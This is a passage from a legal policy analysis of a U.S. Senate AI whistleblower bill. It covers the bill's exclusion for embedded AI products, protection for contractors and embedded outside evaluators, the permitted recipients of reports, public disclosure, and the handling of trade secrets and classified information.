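The bill's definition of an AI system also keeps the 2022 law's exclusion of "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", and gives a word processor and a map navigation system as examples. Consumer chatbots are common commercial products too, so a broad reading of the exclusion would remove some of the best-known AI systems from the definition.

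The better reading is that the exclusion for products with embedded AI does not cover chatbots. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has interpreted the same words in the 2022 law. Its *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025) tells agencies to consider whether a product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. A word processor that uses AI to correct spelling would probably be excluded, while one that people use mainly for its AI features probably would not. A chatbot is widely available, but AI is its main purpose, so the exclusion should not apply. The memo concerns government purchasing and would not bind a court in a whistleblower case, but its reasoning follows the ordinary meaning of "embedded".

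Office software with a powerful built-in assistant is harder to classify, and its classification could change as customers start to buy the software for the assistant. Even if the software is excluded, the exclusion covers the product and not necessarily the model behind it. A developer that left the weights of a leading model unprotected would be unlikely to escape the bill just because the model also runs inside a word processor.

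The exclusion matters more for security vulnerabilities than for AI violations. A security vulnerability must involve emerging technology, which must be an artificial system, so an excluded product can never qualify. An AI violation needs only a connection with artificial intelligence, and Part D covers machine-learning techniques wherever they appear. Suppose a navigation app keeps directing drivers onto a collapsed bridge, and its maker ignores the warnings. The app is not an artificial system, but if machine learning chooses the routes, an employee could argue that she is reporting an unanswered danger from the use of AI. Her employer would reply that Congress did not mean to exclude navigation systems in one part of the definition and cover them in another. She could answer that her reading leaves the exclusion a purpose, because it would still limit what counts as a security vulnerability.

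The House draft would end that dispute by omitting the exclusion, but it also omits AI security vulnerabilities. It treats unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident" and provides for reporting such incidents to the federal AI center. If a company unlawfully concealed a theft of the weights, an employee could therefore report a breach of federal law. But an employee who found the weights unprotected before any theft would lack the clear protection that the Senate bill offers.

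## Who is protected and whom they may tell

The U.S. Senate bill protects a report, even of a serious danger, only if the right person makes it to the right recipient. Two definitions determine who that person can be. A "covered individual" includes a current or former employee or independent contractor. An "employer" is any person in commerce who "pays any compensation" to a covered individual in exchange for work. The bill forbids only employers to retaliate, so its protection depends on who pays the worker.

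### Employees and contractors

The bill would protect workers of any rank or job, whether or not their employer builds AI. It would cover a receptionist at a hospital that uses a diagnostic model as well as the chief scientist of the company that trained it. It would also forbid retaliation after a job ends, so a company could not blacklist an engineer who resigned in March and wrote to a regulator in June. A different company could still refuse to hire her because of the letter, since it has never employed her. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends also covering job applicants, board members and people whom a company wrongly suspects of whistleblowing, none of whom the bill mentions.

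S. 1792 names independent contractors in its definition of who is covered, and it protects them on the same terms as employees. Sayidali and colleagues imply otherwise when they write that the defense-bill amendment strengthens the proposal by extending protection to contractors. The bill does leave a gap for people who work for an AI company through another firm. A data labeler on a staffing agency's payroll is the agency's employee. If she reported the AI company to the FBI, the agency could not fire her for it, even if the AI company asked it to. But she would probably have no claim against the AI company for asking.

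A whistleblower may not be able to sue the manager who fired her, even though the definition of "employer" also lists officers, employees and agents. The definition requires that the employer pay the worker, and managers do not normally pay their staff themselves.

California's SB 53 protects a much smaller group than the federal bill would. According to Gantt, a Harvard law student who compared the two measures for the blog OnLabor, it covers only certain employees of frontier developers, companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. These employees must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and Gantt finds it unclear who fits that description. The federal bill would cover a tester who measures whether a model can help build a weapon, a freelancer who does the same job, and an engineer who maintains the storage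 servers and notices a danger by chance. SB 53 surely covers the tester but may not cover the engineer, and it excludes the freelancer because she is not an employee.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

The bill's definitions fit poorly with the recent practice of outside evaluators working inside AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. The six evaluators publish their own findings, which Anthropic cannot veto, although it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as offering assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source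 code, training data and discussions with the engineers responsible.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms for one of these teams. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, with access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI provides devices, workspace and computing power but does not pay Transluce or its staff. Resources provided for the work would hardly count as compensation, so OpenAI is not the evaluators' employer under the bill.

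Suppose a Transluce employee working on the pilot with OpenAI discovers that OpenAI has given a federal regulator false test results, and she tells the FBI. The bill would protect her job at Transluce, because Transluce is her employer and the bill also covers violations by other companies. It would not stop OpenAI from ending the pilot. If OpenAI kept the right it has in the pilot to approve Transluce's staff, it could also reject her for the fuller assessment the two organizations plan for early 2027.

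Gitau and colleagues consider this a serious gap, because evaluators are well placed to notice when a company reports its test results selectively or designs a test that understates what a model can do. The gap also affects internal reports, because the bill protects only those made to people at the worker's own employer. The evaluator would be protected if she alerted her supervisor at Transluce, but not if she alerted a manager at OpenAI.

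Evaluators can lack protection against an AI company even when it pays their employer. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. But if Accenture pays the evaluators' salaries, then on a plain reading of the bill only Accenture is their employer. A freelance evaluator whom Anthropic paid directly would have full protection against Anthropic. The bill thus gives less protection to evaluators who are more independent, although Anthropic lists financial independence as something a good evaluator needs.

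A lawyer for the evaluators could argue for a broader reading. Under the bill, "covered individual" *includes* employees and contractors, which leaves room for others. The lawyer could also cite *Lawson v. FMR LLC*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at public companies. The whistleblowers in that case worked for private firms that advised and managed Fidelity's mutual funds, which were public companies with no employees of their own. The Court held, six to three, that Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees of a public company's contractors. It reasoned that Congress had passed the act after the collapse of Enron, whose outside accountants and lawyers had been in a position to see the fraud.

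*Lawson* would help the evaluators less than Gitau and colleagues imply by calling the concern in that case "directly analogous" to the evaluators' problem. The whistleblowers in *Lawson* had sued their own employers, and the Court held that a contractor may not retaliate against its own staff. The AI bill already bars Transluce and Accenture from doing that. The evaluators lack protection from the AI company, which was not the issue in *Lawson*. The AI bill also requires the employer to have paid the worker, a condition that Sarbanes-Oxley does not spell out.

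An amendment would be more reliable than litigation, as the history of Sarbanes-Oxley shows. Gitau and colleagues recount that Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy, who wrote the law's whistleblower provision, objected when the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints. Many of those whistleblowers had worked for private subsidiaries of public companies. In 2010 Congress extended the law to subsidiaries.

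Gitau and colleagues propose that the AI bill protect anyone a company has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. The ban on retaliation would then apply to any entity that can influence that person's work through a written contract, whether or not it pays them. They would also replace "individual" with "person", a term that includes organizations, so that an evaluation organization such as METR could sue in its own name. This matters because a company might punish an evaluator by cutting off the whole organization.

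The amendment should also list the loss of access to a model as a form of retaliation. The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of employment or contract work, and an evaluator's access is arguably neither. Companies might object that they admit evaluators voluntarily and would admit fewer if ending a pilot could lead to a lawsuit. The bill's burden of proof partly answers this objection, because a company could defend itself by showing that it would have ended the access anyway, which would be easy if the agreement had a fixed end date.

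Unpaid red-teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses, often have even less protection. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a company can revoke red-teamers' access under its terms of service, and that independent researchers who probe a system also risk a lawsuit. A red-teamer who receives even a small fee could argue that she is an independent contractor, since the bill refers to "any compensation". An unpaid academic could not make that argument, although the bill would stop her university from punishing her for a protected report. The amendment would help a red-teamer who signed an access agreement, but it would not help an academic who tests a chatbot through its public website, because anyone can use that system.

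### Regulators, Congress and colleagues

Section 3(a) of the U.S. Senate bill protects reports to the following recipients:

- "the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General"
- "a regulatory or law enforcement agency"
- "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress"
- a person with supervisory authority over the worker at her employer
- another individual working for that employer who, as the worker reasonably believes, has authority to "investigate, discover, or terminate the misconduct" or take other action to address it

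The bill lets a worker report to any of these recipients first, so she does not have to tell the company before the government. A worker who reports only to her manager has the same protection as one who goes to the FBI.

The bill also protects anyone who initiates, testifies in or assists an investigation or legal proceeding by a regulator, a law enforcement agency or the Justice Department, or an investigation by Congress. An engineer who answers a committee's questions about a colleague's report would be protected even if she had reported nothing herself. Someone who only helped to draft the report might not be, and the bill does not expressly protect an employee who refuses an order to break the law. Gitau and colleagues would add both protections, which federal employees already have.

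A worker does not have to find the right agency. Although the regulatory official must be "appropriate", the next item on the list covers reports to "a" regulatory or law enforcement agency without that condition. This helps because no federal agency has general responsibility for AI safety. But some of the most knowledgeable parts of government may not qualify as either kind of agency. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models but does not regulate them, and the National Security Agency is an intelligence agency. A worker with a national security concern would be more clearly protected in reporting it to the FBI, which is a law enforcement agency.

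The bill probably also protects reports to state agencies. "The Attorney General" means the head of the U.S. Justice Department, but the bill does not require the regulatory or law enforcement agency to be federal. The comparable list in Sarbanes-Oxley includes the word "Federal", so its absence here looks meaningful. On this reading, a worker could report a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a danger, to California's attorney general. The amendment that Gitau and colleagues propose on state AI laws would remove the doubt by naming state recipients. The same literal reading would cover foreign regulators such as the European Union's AI Office, which runs its own whistleblowing channel, but a court might doubt that Congress meant to include them.

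The bill lists members and committees of Congress among those who may receive reports, but not their staff, who are usually the first to read a whistleblower's message. A court would probably treat a report to a senator's aide as a report to the senator, because otherwise the provision would seldom work. A cautious worker can avoid the issue by addressing her message to the member or committee.

Inside the company, a worker may tell an investigator, a lawyer or a security chief as well as her own manager. It is less clear whether she may tell an outside director, because the bill requires the recipient to be "working for the employer". A director who receives fees for overseeing the company could plausibly meet that test. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is a harder case because, although it hears disputes between OpenAI and Transluce, it belongs to the foundation's board.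 An employee of OpenAI's business might have to show that the committee's members also work for her employer.

The embedded evaluators raise a similar question. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an evaluator from Apollo Research that managers are ignoring a dangerous test result, and OpenAI demotes her. The evaluator's job is to investigate, and the bill does not say that "working for" requires pay. But his independence suggests that he works for Apollo, not OpenAI. The engineer would be safer if she also told her manager.

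Reporting problems is part of safety staff's job. Ganz and Koch warn that employers may argue that such "duty speech" is not whistleblowing, and they want laws to protect it explicitly. The bill has no exception for routine reports, so a tester who sends her manager an alarming result should qualify for protection if the other conditions are met, though the bill does not expressly rule out the employer's argument.

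### Journalists and the public

The list does not include journalists, advocacy groups or the public. Bullock and Arnold conclude that the bill would probably not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. This limit could have mattered around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI parted ways with three researchers it said had broken its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentions reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization. If so, the bill would not have protected that disclosure, however serious the contents. Sending the same material to a member of Congress might have been protected.

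*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes from the firings that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Independent evaluators have only partly changed this. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

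Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure under any of three conditions:

- The worker has already reported the problem, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time.
- She reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
- She reasonably believes that reporting through other channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

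They argue that the bill otherwise leaves a worker to choose between using official channels that may have failed and losing all protection. They also present public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation, since companies could develop AI freely while insiders alerted the public to emerging risks.

The proposal's supporters disagree about whether to protect public disclosure. In a guide from the same month, Ganz and Koch, who also worked on the proposal, advise against it because they say it would be unprecedented in the United States. Such protection would be unusual in a federal law for private workers, but it has some precedent in American law. Teresa Chambers, the Park Police chief, made her protected statement about traffic safety to a *Washington Post* reporter.

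The main argument against the proposal is that it could expose trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors with impunity, and they think the bill sensibly limits who can receive reports. A regulator can keep a report confidential, but published information is available to every rival and foreign government and might also teach readers how to misuse a dangerous model. Supporters could reply that a worker can usually describe a danger without publishing the technical details, and Congress could make withholding those details a condition of protection.

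The imminent danger condition is the easiest to defend, because people could die during a delay. The futility condition is too broad as written. When a danger breaks no law, often no agency has the power to stop it, so a worker could nearly always argue that an official report would be futile. The exception could then leave the rule with little effect. Workers can also reach the public indirectly under the existing list, by telling a member of Congress, who can raise the matter publicly. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in congressional debate.

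### Trade secrets and classified information

The bill protects only a "lawful act", a phrase that also appears in Sarbanes-Oxley, so it would not protect an engineer who broke into a colleague's account to collect evidence. It is less clear whether it would protect an engineer who obtained her evidence through her normal work but whose report reveals a trade secret, such as how her company trained a dangerous model.

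The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), covers confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking. Its wording does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. The immunity is not limited to employees, so an embedded evaluator could also use it, but it does not protect anyone's job or access to a model.

A worker might be able to connect a danger to a suspected violation, for example if the company had misled investors about the danger. But if her main concern was the danger, her employer could argue that she did not make the disclosure "solely" to report a violation.

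A report outside the immunity can still be lawful. The federal crime of stealing trade secrets requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and an engineer who confidentially warns a regulator normally has no such intent. A civil claim would probably rest on her duty of confidentiality, which a court should hesitate to enforce against a report that Congress had chosen to protect. If revealing confidential information always made a report unlawful, the bill's provision on dangers would protect very little, because evidence of a danger at an AI company is nearly always confidential.

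These are good arguments, but the worker might have to make them as a defendant. The bill forbids retaliation but doesn't give whistleblowers immunity from other claims. She could argue that a lawsuit by the company was itself retaliation, but the company would answer that it was enforcing its property rights. Ganz and Koch recommend immunity from civil and criminal liability for protected disclosures. Congress could achieve much of this by extending section 1833(b) to every report the bill protects. Without that change, a worker would reduce her risk by describing what the model did and leaving out how the company built it.

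The bill does not mention classified information, although some AI companies do classified work for the government. Giving classified material to someone without authority to receive it is generally a crime, so it would not be a "lawful act", even if the recipient was on the bill's list. A regulator or congressional aide may have no clearance, and an FBI agent may lack permission to see a particular program's secrets. A worker on a classified project would have to find a listed recipient with the right authorization or leave the classified details out of her report. The list does not name inspectors general, who handle many complaints about classified programs, but those with criminal investigators might count as law enforcement agencies.
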